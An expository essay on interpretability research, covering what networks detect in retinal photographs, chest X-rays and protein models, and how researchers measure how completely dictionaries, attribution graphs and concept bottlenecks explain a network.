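Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict each patient's age, sex, blood pressure and other facts. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of new patients. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

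In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated this result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many training images.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's. The ophthalmologists picked the man's eye 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

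Delavari and colleagues trained their own network on only about 3,300 photographs to find out what the ophthalmologists were missing. It reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its answers and altered photographs to raise its "male" or "female" score. Raising the "male" score added thick, vessel-like tubes and sharpened the edge of the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

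The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses they could test with software measurements, such as "men's vessels have more branches". Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. In men, the vessels are longer in total, have more branches and more nodes (the points where branches meet or end), and cover more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side. The area around the optic disc is also darker in men.

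In the first 100 photographs, vessels covered more of the whole retina in men than in women, by 0.59 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant. In the second round of testing, on another 400 photographs, the difference was only 0.007 standard deviations, so a sensible-sounding description drawn from the network's behaviour turned out to be wrong.

Delavari and colleagues then trained the ophthalmologists for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. Because each pair contains one man's eye and one woman's, these percentages are comparable to an AUC. After training, both groups were about a third of the way from chance to the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues'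 network achieved, though on different photographs.

People did about as well as this network, which Delavari and colleagues consider consistent with people having adopted everything it had learned. But two observers can get the same score using different cues. The study also had no group that practised without the presentation, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed.

The five differences are small. We estimate that a person who counted nodes perfectly and used nothing else would be right about 58% of the time. With perfect measurements of all five, a person would be right about 65% of the time if the five were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because eyes with more nodes also tend to have more branches. The participants did slightly better than 65% by eye. Perhaps their test pairs differed more than the 400 photographs did. Otherwise, they must have learned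 something through practice that none of the five descriptions covers, which would be an unnamed concept.

Some of the pattern may also be a combination of concepts specialists already have. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults from a weighted combination of known measurements, including the angles of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Delavari and colleagues caution that the study tested about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the result is accepted, 0.78 is only about 60% of the way from guessing to the best networks' 0.97, so a good part of what those networks detect still has no description.

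### Located but not described

Heat maps often show only a location. Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to examine maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, but they don't show whether its size, colour, edge or something else matters. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks that the researchers had trained separately, so the network that scored 0.97 may have relied on other areas.

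Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, repeated the first steps of their method on patients with retinal damage from diabetes. Their best network reached an AUC of 0.75. In women, the heat maps highlighted the macula, the central area responsible for sharp vision; in men, the optic disc and the outer vessels. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in women and men, but write that the specific features behind the maps "remain unclear".

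Changing the image gives better evidence of where a network's signal lies than a heat map does. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes networks that predicted whether patients were Black or White from magnetic resonance images of the heart. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and dropped when they cropped the images tightly around it, so most of the signal must lie outside the heart. The heat maps pointed to fat under the skin and to image artefacts, but they don't show what differs about the fat.

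### Only partly explained: race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers define as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even for hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists perform at chance when they try to identify a patient's race from such images, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

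The obvious explanations did not account for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. When the researchers capped the brightness of the X-rays to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

They then degraded the images. A low-pass filter, which keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine texture, reduced performance substantially only once the pictures were badly blurred. A high-pass filter does the opposite, and networks trained on its output kept performing well when the pictures no longer contained any recognisable anatomy. *Reading Race*, the preprint of this study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that the radiologists and other co-authors couldn't tell that these were X-rays. Shrinking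 the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring the test images reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

To find out where the signal was, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine equal parts. When they blanked out any one part, the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was still 0.90 or 0.91. When they trained a network on only one part, the AUC depended on which part it was:

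| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of an image was usually almost as good as the whole. The preprint's figures support this for the top row but not the bottom.

These tests rule out a cause confined to one place, such as a marker in the corner of the film, but not one that affects the whole image. For example, a hospital might X-ray patients from one group in bed more often than other patients, with settings that produce a grainier image. The grain would remain after a high-pass filter and appear in every crop. The networks also worked when the researchers trained them on images from one machine or one hospital, but staff can use the same machine differently for different patients.

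Later work found several signals of this kind. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study by Burns and colleagues in which a network could identify race from a histogram, which counts the pixels of each shade of grey and contains no anatomy. It also cites evidence that the patient's position relative to the machine is a major contributor. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) links a network's predictions to how clearly the bones stand out, the volume of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbones. An expert panel suggested that collarbone height might reflect whether staff had used a portable machine at the bedside.

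*RadDiff* (2026) compares sets of X-rays by describing their differences in ordinary language. X-rays of White patients more often showed certain tubes and implanted devices than those of Asian patients, and the paper concludes that differences in medical practice largely explain the networks' success. But the method can find only differences that someone can put into words, so it would miss a contributor without a name. Separate evidence from heart ultrasound supports *RadDiff*'s conclusion. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals, while predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well.

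The X-ray signal is therefore probably a mixture of several cues, most of which have names. It is less clear that the known cues account for an AUC above 0.95. Researchers could test this by matching patients for position, devices and overall brightness, training a new network and measuring how much its performance drops. If it still did well, other cues would remain to be identified.

A network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find disease and could then read race from its activations, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that race was about as easy to read from its diagnostic networks as from a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that training for diagnosis added little or no reliance on race.

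### Protein features with no database entry

Researchers in these medical cases chose what the network should predict. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) instead looked for concepts that a network had learned without labels. They studied ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers, then compared those features with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins.

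In the best layer, 2,548 features (about 25%) matched a concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons in any layer. Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features have a Swiss-Prot label. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and repeated the procedure, no features matched, so the matches depend on what the network learned.

The matches are looser than they may seem. For example, one feature responds to two amino acids in a region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou count this as finding the region, which is reasonable because the database labels whole regions. But the match only shows where the feature is active and doesn't explain what the two amino acids have in common.

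The other 7,692 features in that layer aren't necessarily new to biology either. One feature without a match responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a shape that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Others may simply respond to one type of amino acid, since even the shuffled network produced hundreds of features like that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of 1,200 features and used them to predict the features' activations. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, and the descriptions were hardly better for features that matched Swiss-Prot well than for the rest.

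Some apparent errors turned out to be labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a short sequence called a Nudix box, and it was strongly active in a protein where Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box but another database, InterPro, does. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a second feature, which marks part of a family of enzymes that cut proteins. A third feature suggests where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this still needs validation.

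The two confirmed missing annotations both involve known concepts. The network helped find new instances of the Nudix box, which biologists already knew about. Neither confirmation turned an unmatched feature into a new biological concept.

### Checking a meaning against an outside measurement

To check a proposed label for a language model's feature, a person or another language model usually has to judge whether a passage counts as "legal text" or "flattery", and that judge may share the labeller's assumptions. Some properties, such as the length of a line, can be measured instead, and such measurements are much more common in biology and medicine. Software can count the branches of a blood vessel, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds magnesium, whatever the labeller expected. Delavari and colleagues discovered from such measurements that their claim about vessels covering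 the whole retina was wrong.

Checking against a second database is weaker than running an experiment, because the second database also lists only patterns that biologists have already defined. Measurements of eyes show that men's retinas are darker around the optic disc, but they don't show whether the network uses this difference. To find out, researchers could darken that area in photographs of women's eyes and see whether the network's "male" score rises.

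Simon and Zou ran a similar experiment on ESM-2. Collagen, a protein in skin and bone, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of their features respond to this pattern. When they strengthened these features at one glycine, the network became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to any glycine had no such effect. The description "glycine at every third position" therefore fits both what activates the three features and how they affect the network's predictions.

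An outside measurement can test even a feature that nobody can describe. Suppose an unlabelled feature is active at ten positions in an enzyme. A laboratory could replace the amino acids at those positions in one copy of the enzyme and at ten other positions in a second copy. If the first copy kept 20% of its activity and the second kept 80%, the feature would seem to mark something the enzyme needs. The comparison positions would have to be equally conserved, meaning that they change just as rarely between species. Otherwise the feature might only mark conserved positions, a concept biologists already have.

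## Measuring how much of a network a set of concepts explains

Completeness measures estimate how much of a network remains unexplained after researchers have labelled every feature they can, which a laboratory test of one feature can't show. They compare a set of concepts with the network's activations, its outputs or the computation in between. The results depend heavily on which comparison is used. For example, one dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98% on one measure and 10% on another. The unexplained part could contain concepts without a human counterpart, but it may also contain ordinary concepts or noise.

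### Accuracy from the concepts alone

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure whether a set of concepts is enough to reproduce a classifier's accuracy. They split the network at some layer and replace that layer's activation with its readings along the concept directions, setting low readings to zero. A small additional network learns to turn these readings back into an activation, which then passes through the rest of the original network. The score is

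completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

If guessing gets 10% of inputs right, the network 90% and the concepts alone 82%, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.90. A completeness of 1 means that the concepts alone give the right answer as often as the full network does, though not necessarily on the same inputs. If each is right on 90% of inputs and they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs and completeness is still 1.

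A single missing concept can cause a low score. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that receives several yes-or-no facts, each true half the time, and outputs whether the number of true facts is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the facts can only guess the answer, so leaving out one concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0. Leaving out a concept that rarely matters has little effect on the score. In the first example, losing a concept that decides one input in a hundred would lower a perfect score by only 0.0125.

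A high score also doesn't mean that people understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out that if completeness is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on other concepts that are hard to explain.

### Variance explained

For language models, researchers more often measure how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

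FVU = average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean

The variance explained is 1 minus this fraction. If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 20 and the average squared error is 4, the FVU is 20% and the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. An exact reconstruction explains 100%, and a dictionary that always returns the mean explains 0%.

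Recent FVU values differ widely between models and layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an FVU of about 11% at one layer and 15–16% at the next. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries to rebuild the output of the neurons in all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, and their best one had an FVU of 27%. When they gave every layer the same number of active entries, the FVU was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer.

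Larger dictionaries explain more of the network, but the gains are small. Each time Zhuo and colleagues doubled the size of the dictionary, the FVU fell by about 11% of its value. If this trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, lowering the FVU from 27% to 1% would take about 30 doublings, or a dictionary almost a billion times as large.

Rebuilding a network's activations perfectly wouldn't prove that a dictionary's entries are concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) notes that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would rebuild each activation perfectly with a single entry but would only be a list of activations.

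The variance explained can also be misleading when a few huge values dominate the activations. If 99.9% of a layer's variance lies along one direction, a dictionary that rebuilds this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance has an FVU of only 0.033%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The distortion is much milder in the dictionaries that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released with *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) for Google's Gemma 3 models, where leaving out the dominant direction roughly doubles the FVU.

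### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

Researchers can also insert the reconstruction into the network and check how well the network still works. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token. In nats, the usual unit, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers compare the losses of the original model, the model with the reconstruction in place of a layer's activation, and an ablated model, in which they set that activation to zero.

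loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as without it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on different amounts of data scored between 98.2% and 99.7%. They used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features for each token, which makes good reconstruction easier but gives a person far more to understand.

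These scores are high partly because setting the activation to zero damages the model so much. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the ablated loss is 10 and the reconstructed loss is 2.144. Loss recovered is then (10 − 2.144)/(10 − 2), or 98.2%. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero might raise the loss to only 5 nats, and the same dictionary would then score 95.2%.

Gao and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts as well as the original does with the dictionary inserted, as a share of the compute used to train the original. Their dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries and a loss recovered of 98.2%, but with it inserted, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models.

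The 10% means that the missing 1.8% of loss recovered is about as important as the improvement researchers get from training with ten times the compute. Language models improve slowly as their training budgets grow, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The 10% doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's concepts.

### Influence through features

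The measures so far compare activations or outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also measure how much of the computation between them goes through features. Each layer of a transformer contains attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues replace the blocks of neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a dictionary whose features each read from one layer and help reconstruct the output of the neurons in that layer and all later layers.

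They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the predicted token, and its links show how strongly each node influences others. The transcoder's reconstructions aren't exact, so the graph also has error nodes, each a list of numbers that makes up the difference. Researchers can examine a feature to see what activates it, but they can't interpret an error node this way.

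Two scores measure how much these error nodes matter. The *completeness score* is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from tokens and features, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the prediction. The *replacement score* is the share of the input's influence on the prediction that doesn't pass through any error node.

Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B determines the prediction. At each of the three steps, 20% of the influence comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the errors accumulate along the path.

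In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37. Separate transcoders generally produce longer paths, with more steps where errors can enter. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues report an average completeness score of 0.90 and an average replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts.

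A replacement score of 1 means that no influence passes through error nodes, but a graph can have that score without anyone understanding it. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph built from all of a network's own neurons scores exactly 1, even though many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The scores also leave out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show which information moved between positions but not why. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. An explanation can therefore get a high score while omitting the most interesting step.

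Without its error nodes, the replacement works much less well. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. They included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so this figure would be higher for ordinary text. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related kind of graph in which removing certain error nodes severely disrupts the model.

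### Known positions on a game board

None of these measures shows which concepts are missing. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by studying networks that contain information researchers can list in advance. It used one small transformer trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place and flip discs on an 8-by-8 board. The networks received only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from their activations almost perfectly.

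For chess, Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 facts about the board, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece, such as "there is a white knight on f3". They trained SAEs and measured how well the features captured these facts. *Coverage* takes the single feature that best detects each fact and averages these features' F1 scores. *Reconstruction* uses every feature that is at least 95% precise for some fact. If any feature for "white knight on f3" is active, the researchers put a white knight on f3. They do the same for the other facts and compare the resulting board with the real one. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

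| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because several features can each detect only some instances of the same fact. Suppose five features each detect a knight on f3 in a different fifth of the games that have one, with no false positives. Each feature has a recall of 20% and an F1 of 0.33, even though together they detect every knight on f3.

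The gap between the SAEs and the probes is useful evidence because we know the network has the missing information. The SAEs failed to isolate even some simple facts that a beginner could state, so when an SAE has no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. The measures also showed a difference that loss recovered did not, since SAEs with 8,192 entries captured more of the board than SAEs with 4,096 but recovered no more loss.

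Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers chose the facts and may have overlooked important ones. A dictionary with a perfect score would have captured every fact on the list, but people wrote that list, so it can't include concepts from M−H, which only the machine has.

### From features to labels

Even if a dictionary captured everything, its labels might not. Suppose it reconstructs 80% of a layer's variance, and features with adequate labels carry 60% of that. Labels then account for 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the variance. Of the remaining 52%, unlabelled or badly labelled features carry 32 percentage points and the dictionary misses 20. (This is only approximate, since features that aren't at right angles share some of their variance.)

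People can follow a path only if every feature on it has an adequate label, so more is lost along a path than at a single feature. Suppose 62% of the influence travels along paths without error nodes, each of these paths passes through two features, and each feature has a 60% chance of having an adequate label. If these chances are independent, people can follow 0.62 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the influence from the input to the prediction.

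Some tools come closer to counting labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of the two graph scores on the website Neuronpedia that give credit only to features someone has put into a group. But people don't necessarily understand every feature in a group. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations of features are typically "much too coarse" to explain exactly when and how strongly the features are active. Any estimate like the 60% above also depends on what counts as an adequate label.

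### When concepts carry more than their labels

A label can also get credit for information it doesn't describe. The clearest examples come from *concept bottleneck models*, which researchers design to base every decision on human concepts. In a network that identifies birds, the first part scores an image for concepts the designers chose, such as "hooked beak" and "red breast", and the second part names the species from these scores alone. The concepts should therefore explain the decision completely.

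A network's concept scores may carry information that isn't part of the concepts, a problem called *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a photograph shows a man. Its score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps predict "male". The score can hold both because it is usually not a plain yes-or-no answer. For young people, it might be 0.95 when the team's name is visible and 0.91 when it isn't. The "young" score would look highly accurate when checked, even though the part of the network that predicts "male" from the scores also uses the second decimal to detect the team's name.

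Leakage makes completeness look higher than it is. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time and the network is right 90% of the time. A classifier that receives the network's concept scores is right 88% of the time, so completeness seems to be 38/40, or 0.95. But a classifier that receives only the correct yes-or-no value of each concept is right 70% of the time, which gives 20/40, or 0.50. The difference comes from information in the scores that the concepts' names don't cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* measures leakage with a similar comparison between classifiers. It notes that leakage can be hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance.

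*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's score contains extra information about the final answer, from inter-concept leakage, where it contains extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four types of model, with one training run each, on scales where 0 means no leakage. Task leakage was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.11 for a version that represents concepts as probability distributions. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the decision.

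The measurements are also not very settled. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own measure mainly on artificial data, and its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no before the second part receives it. Rounding would remove the team's name encoded in the second decimal. The network could still encode the name by calling some older players young, but researchers would see those mistakes when they checked the concept's accuracy.

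SAE features can leak in the same way. Suppose a feature labeled "French text" is more active when the French is formal. A reconstruction that uses the feature's exact strength preserves the formality, so the score counts formality as explained, even though the label doesn't mention it. To prevent this, researchers can predict the feature's strength from the label alone and insert the prediction into the network. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition passed a test of this kind. Passing such a test is much stronger evidence of completeness than a good reconstruction, because the human description does part of the network's computation.

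### Why a high average can hide something important

Most of these measures are averages over many tokens or images, so a component that matters only rarely has almost no effect on them. Suppose a dictionary misses a component that the model needs for one token in 100,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 nats. This is a serious failure. The probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 148, for example from 90% to 0.6%. But the average loss rises by only

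5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats

If the ablated and original losses are 8 nats apart, loss recovered falls by 0.00005/8, or about 0.000006, which would almost never change a score reported to three decimals. Even a dictionary that recovers 99% of the loss leaves a gap of 0.08 nats, as much as 1,600 such components would cause together.

The choice of test data can also hide rare components. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with unusually large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text, and build graphs only for prompts where the model predicts the right token. They have good practical reasons for both choices, but their scores don't cover the excluded cases.

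Weighting components by their effect on behaviour solves a different problem, which is that variance explained gives the most weight to whatever is largest in the activations, even if the network hardly uses it. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison of four dictionaries, the one with the highest FVU, 32%, had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features. To make dictionaries keep what matters for the output, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of theirs on a combination of the usual reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction. This combined error is still an average over tokens, so our rare component would contribute little to it.

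The measurement also depends on which part of the output researchers check. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Researchers who checked only these tokens might conclude that this small part was nearly the whole explanation.

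A component can seem unimportant even on inputs where the network uses it, if another component can do the same job. Researchers often test a component by disrupting it in an otherwise normal run. If either of two components is enough to trigger a refusal, disrupting just one doesn't prevent the refusal, so both seem unimportant. The opposite test starts from a disrupted run and restores one component at a time. This would reveal both components, but it would miss two that only work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two tests.

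A worst-case measure would report the largest change in the output on any input. A score of 100% would mean that replacing the network's activations never changed the output by more than some small amount. Nobody can test a language model on every input, but a random sample can put an upper bound on how common failures are. If 300,000 tokens drawn independently from one kind of text include no failures, we can be 95% confident that failures affect fewer than one token in 100,000 of that kind of text.

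This doesn't protect against inputs that are rare in the sample but that someone might choose on purpose. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

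## What the unexplained part of dictionary reconstructions contains

The error nodes on the scrambled malware request were lists of numbers that nobody could interpret. What a dictionary misses may include concepts that a larger dictionary would find, structure that this kind of dictionary represents badly, noise, and the dictionary's own mistakes. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities, mainly by studying how the error behaves.

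### Where the term "dark matter" comes from

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared the features that dictionaries miss to dark matter. His team at Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 13 million features on a Claude model, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Each would be so rare in the training text that a dictionary might never learn it. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority of all features, though less important because they are uncommon.

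Others now use the term for everything that a reconstruction leaves out, including structure that the method can't represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that researchers also apply it to the influence that passes through error nodes and to the prompts they can't explain. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These quantities can't be converted into one another. The most detailed evidence concerns the error in rebuilding activations.

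### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024, revised 2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested how much of this error a linear map can predict from the original activation. A linear map calculates each output number as a weighted sum of the input numbers.

*Linear error* is the part of the reconstruction error that the best linear map from the activation predicts, and *nonlinear error* is the rest. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has no entry that involves the third. For the activation (3, 4, 2) the error is (0, 0, 2), and for (1, 0, 5) it is (0, 0, 5). A linear map predicts this error perfectly by copying the third number. Suppose instead that the dictionary has an entry for the third neuron, but the entry switches on only when the neuron's activation is above 1. The error is 0.5 when the activation is 0.5 and 0.9 when it is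 0.9, but zero when it is 3. No linear map can match this pattern exactly.

Engels and colleagues used published dictionaries for two older models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They fitted the maps to 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. In the Gemma 2 layers where they compared dictionaries of different sizes, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active entries. The size of the error was easier to predict, and they report that a weighted sum accounted for 70–95% of the variance in its squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers.

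The short length of the reconstructions explains only part of the error that the maps predicted. Gemma 2's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, which would make part of the error a small copy of the activation. Such a copy would point in the same direction as the activation, but the predicted error pointed about 60 degrees away from it.

Researchers can predict the error without understanding it. In the three-neuron example, the map copies the third number even if no one knows what the third neuron responds to. Anyone with the dictionary can calculate the error exactly by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. The experiment shows what form much of the missing information takes, but not what it means.

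### The part that doesn't shrink

In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active entries. (In other layers it fell somewhat.) For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the total error followed the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

where n is the number of entries. According to this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 entries misses about 31% of the variance and one with a million misses about 22%. No dictionary would get below 18.6%, though this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. It also lies above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too.

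Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part. Their first test uses the error's length. Suppose two features are at right angles and have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are on. With both on, the squared length of their sum is 4 + 9 = 13. Twice the first strength plus three times the second is also 13, and the same formula works when only one feature is on. So if a list of numbers is a sum of such features, a weighted sum of those numbers should predict the list's squared length. This worked almost perfectly for whole activations and fairly well for the linear error, but notably less well for the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error therefore probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would capture.

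They also trained new sparse autoencoders on the two parts of one dictionary's error, which were about equal in size. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated labelling. These differences are modest and come from a single dictionary, so they are weak evidence for two distinct kinds of error.

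Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction inside the model. Each reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error matters. But that error doesn't have to contain concepts the dictionary lacks. If a dictionary has an entry for French text and sets it to 4 when it should be 5, adding back the missing 1 will help the model, even though the dictionary already had the concept.

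Engels and colleagues suspect that much of the nonlinear error is of this kind. They divide the total error into features not yet learned, a dense component that a sparse dictionary can't capture, and mistakes the dictionary introduces. To test whether they could separate these three parts, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were real activations, removed some entries and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates tracked the noise closely. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed, so it depends on how a network's features are arranged.

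A slower but better procedure for choosing the active entries reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If poor choices of entries caused most of the nonlinear error, the better procedure should have reduced it.

### Whether the error does unusual damage

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a model's activation with its dictionary reconstruction raised the model's loss more than a random change of the same size did. He called the errors "pathological". If he was right, dictionaries would be missing what the model relies on most. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies found that the effect disappears when the random change is replaced by one along the difference between two real activations.

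The second comparison seems fairer because the difference between two real activations consists of information that varies from text to text, whereas a random direction in a layer with thousands of neurons may have little to do with anything the model uses. The replies suggest that a dictionary's errors are about as harmful as ordinary changes of content, which could still do a great deal of damage.

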